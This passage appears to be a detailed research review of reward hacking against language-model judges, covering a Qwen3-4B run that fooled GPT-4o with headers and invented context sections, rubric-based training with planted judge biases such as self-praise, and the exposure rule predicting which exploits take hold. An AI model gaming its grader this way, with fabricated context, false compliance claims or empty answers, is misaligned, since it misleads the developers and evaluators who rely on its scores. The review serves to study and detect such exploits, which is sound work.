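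GPT-4o also graded the models on 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built the original SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) by removing near-duplicates, questions with faulty reference answers and some of the easier questions.

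The Qwen3-4B model trained only on HotpotQA stayed near 5% on SimpleQA for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its SimpleQA score rose to about 95%, and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other fifteen runs.

A real score of 95% would be extraordinary. Without a search tool, GPT-4o itself answered 34.4% of SimpleQA Verified correctly in Haas and colleagues' tests, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark tests which obscure facts a model has memorised, and training on HotpotQA questions would not teach Qwen3-4B who won a particular award in 2010.

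### Searching the answers for the reference

Su checked the grades with a simple text search, which counted an answer as a match if it contained the reference answer or its significant words. The table's last column converts Su's percentages into numbers of answers.

| Model | Judged correct | Contained the reference | Judged correct without containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 1 of 8 |
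| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% | 40 of 47 |
| Qwen3-4B, one of the mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% | 2 of 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2 of 6 |

If a match means a correct answer, Qwen3-4B knew no more after training than before. What changed was GPT-4o's false-positive rate, which rose from 1 in 138 wrong answers to 40 in 140, or 29%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o judged 50.7% of the trained model's answers correct, but only 16.0% contained the reference. (The post's opening summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the answers judged correct. It is a share of all 150 answers. Among the 47 judged correct, about 15% contained the reference.)

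The peak of about 95% comes from the curve that Su recorded during training, while the 31.3% comes from a fixed sample of 150 questions graded at the end. Su does not explain the gap, which is too large to be chance because the standard error on 150 questions is only about 4 points. Su reports no text search for the answers at the peak, so the 6.7% is comparable only with the 31.3%.

A text search is a rough test of correctness. It can miss a right answer that is worded differently, especially a date or a number. On its page *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, classes 22% of the answers as dates and 19% as numbers. Haas and colleagues accept a range for many numerical answers. For example, they count 8,333 as correct when the reference is 8,282, but a search for "8,282" would miss it. The search can also count a wrong answer as a match if it contains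 the right name.

These errors are unlikely to explain the gap. If the search missed many right answers, it should also have missed them for the other three models, but for each of those the judge accepted only one or two answers that the search didn't match. The trained model also wrote longer answers, which gave the significant words more chances to appear. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 24–39% for the share judged correct and 4–12% for the share containing the reference.

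Another innocent explanation, that the model learned to guess instead of declining to answer, seems unlikely. More correct guesses would have produced more matches with the reference, but the number of matches fell slightly, from twelve to ten. Training did encourage guessing, because Su's reward gave nothing for declining, and some models do decline many of these questions. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them until the prompt urged it to answer.

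Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The share judged correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and 95–97% of individual answers got the same grade in all five rounds, so random noise in the grading didn't cause the high score. A team that checked its result by repeating the grading would have become more confident in a false score.

### A judge that had the correct answer

Wei and colleagues wrote the grading prompt that Su used in training. It defines a correct answer as one that fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, so an answer without the reference answer should fail. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with only two of the grades, but those answers came from ordinary models.

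GPT-4o draws on its own knowledge when grading answers, even when its instructions tell it only to compare them with a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that it graded 97–99% of ordinary answers correctly when it had the true reference. When they replaced the references with wrong ones and told the judges to grade against those, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the wrong reference because it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

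Lee and colleagues' finding mainly concerns judges rejecting answers that match, whereas Su's judge accepted answers that did not. An earlier case, closer to Su's, appears in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A training run collapsed when the policy began replying with only openers such as "Solution", which the judge accepted despite having the reference answer. When the researchers tried such replies on other judges, GPT-4o graded the words "Thought process:" as correct for 28.9% of the questions in one dataset.

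In Zhou's most effective defence, a judge could accept an answer only if it matched the judge's own. Su's judge had something better than its own answer to compare against, but no rule outside the model required the verdict to follow from that comparison. GPT-4o read everything together and produced a grade, so the rest of the text could influence the grade.

### Headers, bullet points and invented context

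The trained model wrote longer answers with headers, bold type and bullet points, and divided them into blocks with labels such as "Key context:", "Clarification:" and "Final Answer:". On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Invented "Key context" sections appeared in 55% of its answers, compared with at most 13% in the other runs.

Su treats all this as formatting that leaves the facts of the answer unchanged. Headers and bullet points do, but an invented context section adds false statements that may make a wrong answer look well supported. Extra material can confuse this grader even when it is true. Haas and colleagues graded each answer in a set ten times with the same prompt, at a setting that made the output very random, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Right answers with additional information were one recurring type. They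 revised the prompt to tell the judge to ignore everything except the part that directly answers the question.

To test the effect of style alone, Su had GPT-4o rewrite answers from several models with more structure, without changing the answer itself, and then grade them again. Su repeated this with a second rewriter, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are different OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of answers judged correct.

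| Qwen3-4B version | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Maths reward only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | not reported |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
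| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Rewriting raised the scores of the ordinary versions by 7 to 17 points, but it lowered the score of the version with the exploit by 1 to 5 points in three of its four tests. Su concludes that the exploit version's style already suited the judge so well that any change could only lower its score.

The fourth test contradicts this. When GPT-4o rewrote the exploiting model's SimpleQA answers, the model's score rose by 10 points, nearly as much as the 11 or 12 points the ordinary versions gained, although the post's summary says this model "barely moves". The exploit had evidently not reached the limit of what GPT-4o would accept on SimpleQA. The losses on the other three tests amount to between two and eight answers out of 150, so they may be chance.

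The gains of the ordinary versions may not come from style alone either. GPT-4o can answer about a third of these questions correctly, and GPT-5 and o3 about half, far more than Qwen3-4B can. A rewriter could therefore correct a wrong answer while adding headers. GPT-4o could have produced the untrained model's whole 12-point gain by correcting just 18 of that model's 142 rejected answers. Such corrections would explain the larger gains with the second rewriter just as well as a better style would. Su could test this by running the text search on the rewritten answers, but the post doesn't report doing so.

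The rewriting may also have led GPT-4o to accept some right answers it had wrongly rejected. Before training, five of the model's twelve answers that contained the reference had failed. If rewriting made all five pass, that would account for about 3 of the 12 points. For the version with mixed rewards, ten such answers had failed, which could account for almost 7 of its 12 points. Structure probably affects GPT-4o's grading, but the test doesn't show by how much.

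No ordinary version scored above 22% on SimpleQA, even after a rewriter added headers and bullet points to its answers, while the exploiting model scored 31.3% with its own text. The added formatting therefore didn't reproduce the whole effect. The invented context may account for the rest, and Su could test this by deleting those sections while keeping the formatting.

### New questions and a new judge

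Testing a model on held-out questions, which are not used in training, helps detect memorisation because a model that has only learned the answers to its training questions will do badly on new ones. Qwen3-4B had learned a way of presenting answers to GPT-4o that also worked on new questions. A header or an invented context section can accompany an answer to any question, so this kind of exploit should work wherever the same judge grades the answers.

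In the earlier experiments on Arena-Hard-V2 and maths answers, policies also fooled judges not used in their training. In Su's experiment, the questions changed but the judge stayed the same. The result shows that the exploit generalised to new questions, but not whether another developer's model would have accepted the answers. The high SimpleQA score was therefore not independent evidence that the model had improved, even though the benchmark had been kept out of training. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this kind of hazard circularity, in which an evaluator's assumptions and the design of the system it evaluates reinforce each other.

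Qwen3-4B gets more than nine in ten SimpleQA questions wrong, which also left a lot of room for a false gain. On a much easier benchmark, the same exploit would have added far less to the score, and Su might not have noticed it.

### One run in sixteen

The exploit appeared in a single run, and Su does not report repeating that run with another random seed. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were trained on the same questions with the same judge and did not learn the exploit. This makes it hard to say how often such training would go wrong, but it casts little doubt on what happened in the one run.

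A later paper, *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), helps explain why the same judge can be exploited in one run and not in another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce 14 known kinds of empty reply at different rates, then trained it on maths problems against judges that had the reference answer. For each kind of reply, they calculated what they call exposure, the expected number of times per training step that the judge would reward it at the start. Exposure is the rate at which the policy produces that kind of reply, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it and by the 256 answers in each step. If the policy produces an exploit in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts half of them, the exploit's exposure is 2.56.

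An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of the 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, an exploit took hold in just one of three runs on hard problems. The policies in those three runs started out producing the exploits at different rates.

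Lower exposure may also explain why Su's two runs of Qwen3-4B with mixed rewards stayed flat. HotpotQA made up only 40% or 45% of their training questions, so an exploit would have earned fewer than half as many rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues found that halving the exposure roughly doubled the number of steps before an exploit took hold. The mixed runs might therefore have needed many more steps to reach the same point, perhaps more than they were trained for. This comparison is rough because Lyu and colleagues planted much cruder exploits than the one Qwen3-4B found for itself.

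### A new judge prompt

Su then replaced the training judge. The old judge's prompt was long, with worked examples for each grade and rules for special cases such as typing errors. The new prompt is five lines long. It asks whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference and allows only "correct" or "incorrect" as a reply. Su has since trained many more models with the new judge and has not seen the exploit again.

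The new prompt may well be better, since it makes comparison with the reference central to the task. But Su changed several things at once, including the instructions, examples, number of possible grades and randomness of the judge's output. The post also doesn't say whether GPT-4o still does the grading. The later runs used different models, training data and prompts, so their policies may rarely have produced anything that either judge would wrongly accept.

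The exploit was rare with the old judge too, so the absence of new cases is weaker evidence that the new judge prevents it. If each run with the old judge had a one-in-sixteen chance of producing the exploit, sixteen more runs would have shown no cases about 36% of the time. It would take 47 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, and Su doesn't say how many runs used the new judge. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to fool it would again appear to improve on both sets of questions. A sudden jump to 95% would be noticeable, but a slow rise of a few points could be mistaken for learning unless someone searched the answers for the reference.

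Su could test whether the new prompt resists this exploit by using it to regrade the answers that fooled the judge under the old prompt. Finding out which change mattered would take more work, because Su would have to make one change at a time and repeat the original run several times for each.

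## Rubric-trained models checked by stronger judges and by Arena-Hard

Most of the training judges described so far gave one overall verdict on an answer. Many developers instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and third, its reward is 0.7. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

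*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include giving the usual range as 1 to 4 years, using the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and listing at least three anatomical factors. Such criteria leave less to the judge's discretion than a request for an overall score, so a rubric should make a judge harder to fool.

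Rubrics can still mislead training if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves something out and a poor answer meets all its criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, concludes that rubric judges err mostly by being too lenient. On the harder half of one set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85%, where guessing gets 50%. Liu and colleagues had already found that rubrics did not protect a judge that scored without reasoning.

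### A judge with a planted bias

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a known bias to the reward. In its set-up, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 when it finds it. An answer that meets half the rubric and contains self-praise thus gets the same reward as a perfect answer without self-praise.

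The researchers trained Qwen3-4B as the policy and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They trained it on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions. Each run had one planted bias, which favoured particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise or a fixed format. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus from the planted bias while its rubric score fell or levelled off. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of answers, and their scores differed from the rubric judge's by 0.095 on average.

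Self-praise took hold late, at about step 478 on the instruction tasks and step 460 on the health questions. In the first 60 steps on the instruction tasks, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so training for good answers initially discouraged it. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers and took hold by step 116. A short training run could therefore have shown no obvious problem even though the judge had a large bias.

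The table shows the trained models' scores on a benchmark for their own kind of task and on Arena-Hard. The researchers report no scores for the two runs without hacking.

| Planted bias | Instruction tasks: IFBench | Instruction tasks: Arena-Hard | Health questions: HealthBench | Health questions: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
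| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
| Tone | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |

The IFBench result is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built the benchmark in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) entirely from constraints that a program can check. It has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7, almost ten points below the model trained without a bias and eight below the untrained one.

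The damaged model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard and the clean model scored 8.5, so anyone who looked only at this benchmark would have preferred the damaged one. But the untrained model had already scored 10.3, so training with the bias produced almost no gain. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't state which version or judge of Arena-Hard it used. With 500 prompts, the difference between two independent scores of this size would have a standard error of almost 2 points, so the lead over the clean model could easily be chance. Arena-Hard failed to detect serious damage here, whereas it rewarded an exploit in the case of Liu and colleagues' refusing policy.

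Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model that compares answers on Arena-Hard favors the learned habits. Their health results count against this as a general explanation, because self-praise there came with drops from 10.6 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard and from 47.4 to 36.1 on HealthBench. Another possible reason is that a model scoring about 10 on Arena-Hard has little room to fall. Scores on WritingBench, which is also graded by a language model, did fall after the instruction training, from 4.4 for the clean model to 3.9 for the one trained with the self-praise bias.

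Reading the answers over the course of training was more informative. The researchers gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers and total scores from each of the six hacked runs, without telling it about the planted bias. The agent detected hacking in all six and placed its start an average of 20 steps from the reference point. A simpler monitor that judged samples from each step in isolation missed hacking in three. All the test runs contained hacking, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

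Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, saw a similar pattern without planting a bias. They trained policies with several rubric-based judges. The policy trained with the most accurate pairwise judge gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, but its score fell from 51.7 to 39.3 on MulDimIF, an instruction-following benchmark, and from 77.0 to 73.8 on IFEval, an older benchmark related to IFBench. The trained policy claimed to have complied with the instructions in 56 of 541 answers, compared with one answer from the untrained model.

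With style control, the Arena-Hard gain shrank to 2.5 points, so length and formatting probably explain most of the gain. They probably do not explain most of the refusing policy's high score.

### Three stronger judges with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how far stronger judges confirm the gains from ordinary rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b, as their gold standard.

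Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models accepted it. Zhou's unanimous panel in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had accepted many wrong answers because its members found the same ones convincing. This panel used much stronger models, and its scores were never used as a reward.

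To see what the policy had just learned, the researchers then took the criteria that the training judge credited at one check but not at the previous one, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. The table also shows the share of all criteria that each training judge credited against the panel's majority before training.

| Training judge | Questions | Credited against the panel's majority before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
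|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the panel confirmed at most 35% of the new medical credits and 25% of the new science credits. The true shares are probably lower, because these figures include criteria that only one of the three models accepted. With gpt-oss-120b, at least one panel member accepted between 72% and 85% of the new credits.

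These percentages reflect ordinary judge error as well as learned exploitation. An error-prone judge's verdicts change most often on borderline criteria, so many new credits would be wrong even without training. This helps explain the high starting figures. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. The rise was about as large when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

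Training with the weak judge improved the answers for a while, by the panel's measure. The panel's medical score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 350, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Its science score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 at step 250 and ended at 0.353. GPT-4o-mini's own scores peaked at the last or second-to-last check, so they gave no sign that training should stop.

GPT-4.1 also graded the policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge again rose and then fell, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says this policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. GPT-4.1 is the judge that Liu and colleagues' policies fooled on Arena-Hard, and it comes from the same developer as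 GPT-4o-mini. Its scores still showed the decline, so a second judge doesn't always have to come from another family.

GPT-4o-mini was not much worse than the other judges at matching medical and science experts' marks on a fixed set of ordinary answers. Its agreement with the experts (macro-F1, on a 100-point scale) was 76 in medicine and 75 in science, compared with 80 for gpt-oss-120b and 79–81 for the panel members. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a modest difference on ordinary answers became a large one once a policy trained against the judge. The experts did not mark the trained policies' answers, so the panel's reliability on those is an assumption.

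The exploits were also much simpler than an invented usage policy. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. In one group, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by explaining fewer than the three required items. In another, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the third, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. A more careful reader can catch such mistakes without having to recognise a trick, and the strong judge made them about one-seventh as often, in almost the same proportions.

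### What the rubric leaves out

A panel that grades answers against the training rubric can't detect a fault that the rubric ignores. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare the untrained policy with the one trained on medical questions using gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't.

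The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Part of the reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

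The prompt for the comparison without a rubric may exaggerate the decline. Its instructions were to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell much less in the same comparison, from 4.64 to 4.41. No one collected human ratings of the answers produced after training, so the size of the real loss is uncertain.

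*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took no part in training, to grade a medical policy's answers against two sets of criteria. Training raised the policy's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those it was trained on, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were held out of training. Because the judge and the trained policy were the same in both cases, the opposite results came from the criteria.

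The researchers attribute much of this to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much reward as telling someone to go to hospital, and is far easier to learn. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the same as the random effect of rewording an answer. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the trained model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0, still far below the untrained model.

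Judges without a rubric also don't always show whether training improved a model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%, so the conclusion would depend on the choice of judge. The policy trained on dialogue improved from 12.9 to 17.3 on Arena-Hard, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for it on the held-out dialogue criteria fell by 7.1 points.

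### Training on a changing part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tracked the gap between a weak and a strong judge's scores on new tasks, then tried to reduce it. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on a benchmark whose prompts and criteria it had not trained on. The benchmark was the hard part of HealthBench for the medical policies and 368 questions from ResearchQA for the science policies. Claude costs about twenty times as much to run, so a team might use it for occasional checks but not as the training judge.

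For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. The late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit.

Consistent strictness could explain why one judge gives lower scores throughout, but not why its scores fall while the other judge's rise. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the divergence, not the size of the gap, as their sign of hacking. They acknowledge that Claude's errors might also change as the answers change. The long answers full of empty headings make real deterioration the more likely explanation.

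Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step but always keeps at least three. The same criteria apply to all answers to a prompt within a step, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra grading calls.

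Randomly removing criteria makes it riskier to rely on just one. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 2. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second. The researchers suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they haven't shown that it causes the improvement.

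The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400–600, when the ordinary runs had passed their peaks.

| Policy and questions | Full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

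The 8-billion-parameter policy in science improved the most, by 7 points. The rewards on the training prompts stayed about the same, so dropout didn't simply slow learning. But with 50% of the criteria removed, that policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the ordinary run. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that the dropout run averaged later, so saving the policy when Claude's score peaked would have helped more than dropout, provided the team could afford the checks.

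Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward a numbered list and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole. Claude's scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout at the same rate.

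Those differences are hard to trust because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which they ran twice with each kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, no better than the 23.2 from training on the full rubric. Block Dropout scored 25.1 and then 25.9. It did 1.1 points worse than ordinary dropout in the first pair of runs and 2.8 points better in the second, which is the advantage reported. Only the larger gains in science clearly exceed this variation.

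### How often a second judge exposes the exploit

In these studies, exploits usually did not fool a stronger judge as well. In all the runs where GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, which covered six policies and two subjects, a stronger judge's score stopped following the training judge's. Most of Liu and colleagues' policies showed the same divergence. A team that checks a cheap training judge against a better one from another model family therefore has a good chance of noticing the problem, often early enough to save a better version of the policy.

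Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than disagreement. The panel mostly agreed with gpt-oss-120b when it used the rubric, but its members preferred the untrained model when they set the rubric aside. The policy could score well without misleading the panel about the criteria, because its long answers met them despite containing more errors. Replacing the judge can't reveal this kind of failure if the rubric stays the same, but giving a second judge different criteria can.

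The rubric studies also leave the most worrying case untested. Liu and colleagues' successful exploits emerged in training against judges that had learned to reproduce a stronger judge's reasoning. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues used such a judge. Their checks exposed simple mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, but that is little reassurance that the same checks would expose a policy that invents its own rules.

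## Why an exploit works on a judge the policy never met

Training rewards an exploit for working on the training judge, whether or not it would work on other judges. The exploit therefore raises a benchmark score only if training makes it common and the benchmark judge happens to have the same weakness.

### Which exploit training finds

Lyu and colleagues' rule is that the exploit with the highest exposure (the number of rewards it earns per training step at the start) takes hold first. Suppose each step uses 256 answers. In 2% of them, the policy skips the problem and writes that its advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these. That exploit earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. In another 1%, the policy writes that unnamed theorems prove it right, and the judge accepts 90% of these, which earns about 2.3 rewards per step. The exploit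 that cites algorithms is therefore likely to take hold first, even though the judge accepts the one that cites theorems more often.

Lyu and colleagues ran almost the same test. They mixed the two claims into a policy's fine-tuning data at 2% and 1%, then trained it against a small Qwen maths model in two runs. The policy produced the second claim less often than its share of the data, so the measured exposures were further apart than in the example, at about 3.3 for the first claim and 0.9 and 1.35 for the second. The first claim took hold before the second in both runs, at steps 50 and 60.

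In the main experiment, which planted 14 patterns at once, the rule correctly identified the winning pattern in all 12 runs where an exploit took hold, while the acceptance rate alone did so in six. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern was neither the policy's most common one nor the one the judge accepted at the highest rate.

The first exploit a policy learns may not last. In one of the two runs above, the theorem claim had replaced the algorithm claim by step 300. Once most answers in each group use one exploit, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often than the dominant one. Long training therefore favours exploits that almost always work on the training judge, as long as the policy still produces them.

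Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns because the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every such answer would have given only about 0.03 rewards per step. In the main 300-step runs, nothing with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Policies without planted exploits probably start from things they already write, such as refusals, headers and confident working. The exploits in the earlier experiments look like exaggerated versions of these.

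### Why hard prompts made the difference

Exploits took hold only when the policy trained on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. An exploit took hold only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none.

The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the empty replies on both sets. But each accepted answer earned a larger advantage on hard problems because the judges accepted fewer answers there. If a judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − *q*)/8*q*). Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, which gives advantages of 1.8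 and 0.7 respectively.

Training also makes an exploit less likely each time the judge rejects it, so the exploit becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The judge accepts the algorithm claim 61% of the time. That is far above the acceptance rate for the policy's other answers on hard problems, but slightly below the rate on easy ones, where training would discourage the claim.

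This fits two of the earlier cases, in which the policy mostly failed, so a trick that sometimes worked could raise its reward a lot. Zhou's policy got only a fifth of its maths problems right, and GPT-4o graded only about 30% of the HotpotQA answers from Su's model as correct before the exploit appeared.

### Stronger training judges

A better judge should leave fewer exploits to find. Wang tested this with maths judges that could not see the correct answers. Wang first measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang then trained policies against the judges and recorded how much each judge's false-positive rate rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

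Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so the relationship is fairly clearly negative, but its strength is uncertain.

Even the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up accepting about half of the policies' wrong answers, and the others accepted 76% to 99%.

Wang's results suggest that a judge's absolute ability matters more than its lead over the policy, though twelve combinations are too few to settle the question. One policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge six times its size, and another against a 7-billion-parameter judge five times its size. Training reached the same level of fooling about 2.6 times sooner against the smaller judge.

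Accuracy also stops being a good guide once the judge is fine-tuned. Wang used ordinary chat models, whereas Lyu and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model with a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet exploits took hold in all three of its runs on hard problems and in only one of the original model's. The verifier accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, although the two judges had slightly different prompts.

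Both studies explain how a policy comes to fool the judge that trains it, but neither tests whether the exploit transfers to a benchmark. Lyu and colleagues added three judges, but used them for training, to see whether the exposure rule still worked. Wang regraded some answers with one Llama model.

### How a stricter judge can produce a wider exploit

Together, the two steps mean that training can spread an exploit that transfers poorly, even when the policy also produces one that transfers well. Suppose a policy writes an empty reply in 1% of its answers and a detailed fake solution in 0.1%. The training judge accepts 90% of the empty replies and 80% of the fakes, so the exposures are 2.3 and 0.2. Training therefore spreads the empty reply. The benchmark judge accepts 70% of the fakes but only 5% of the empty replies, so the benchmark score collapses.

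Now suppose the developers notice the empty replies and make the training judge reject them. The policy would then learn the fake solution instead. That might take about eleven times as many steps, but once the fake solution becomes common, the benchmark judge accepts it too, so the failure is harder to notice than the empty replies were.

The numbers are invented, but Lyu and colleagues tested part of the explanation. In two runs, they added a rule that rejected the winning exploit and trained again. A different exploit took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run, and 20 steps later in the other. They didn't check whether the new exploits worked on other judges.

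### The cases side by side

The table shows how far exploits carried over in the main experiments. Each percentage is the rise in the outside judge's false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise.

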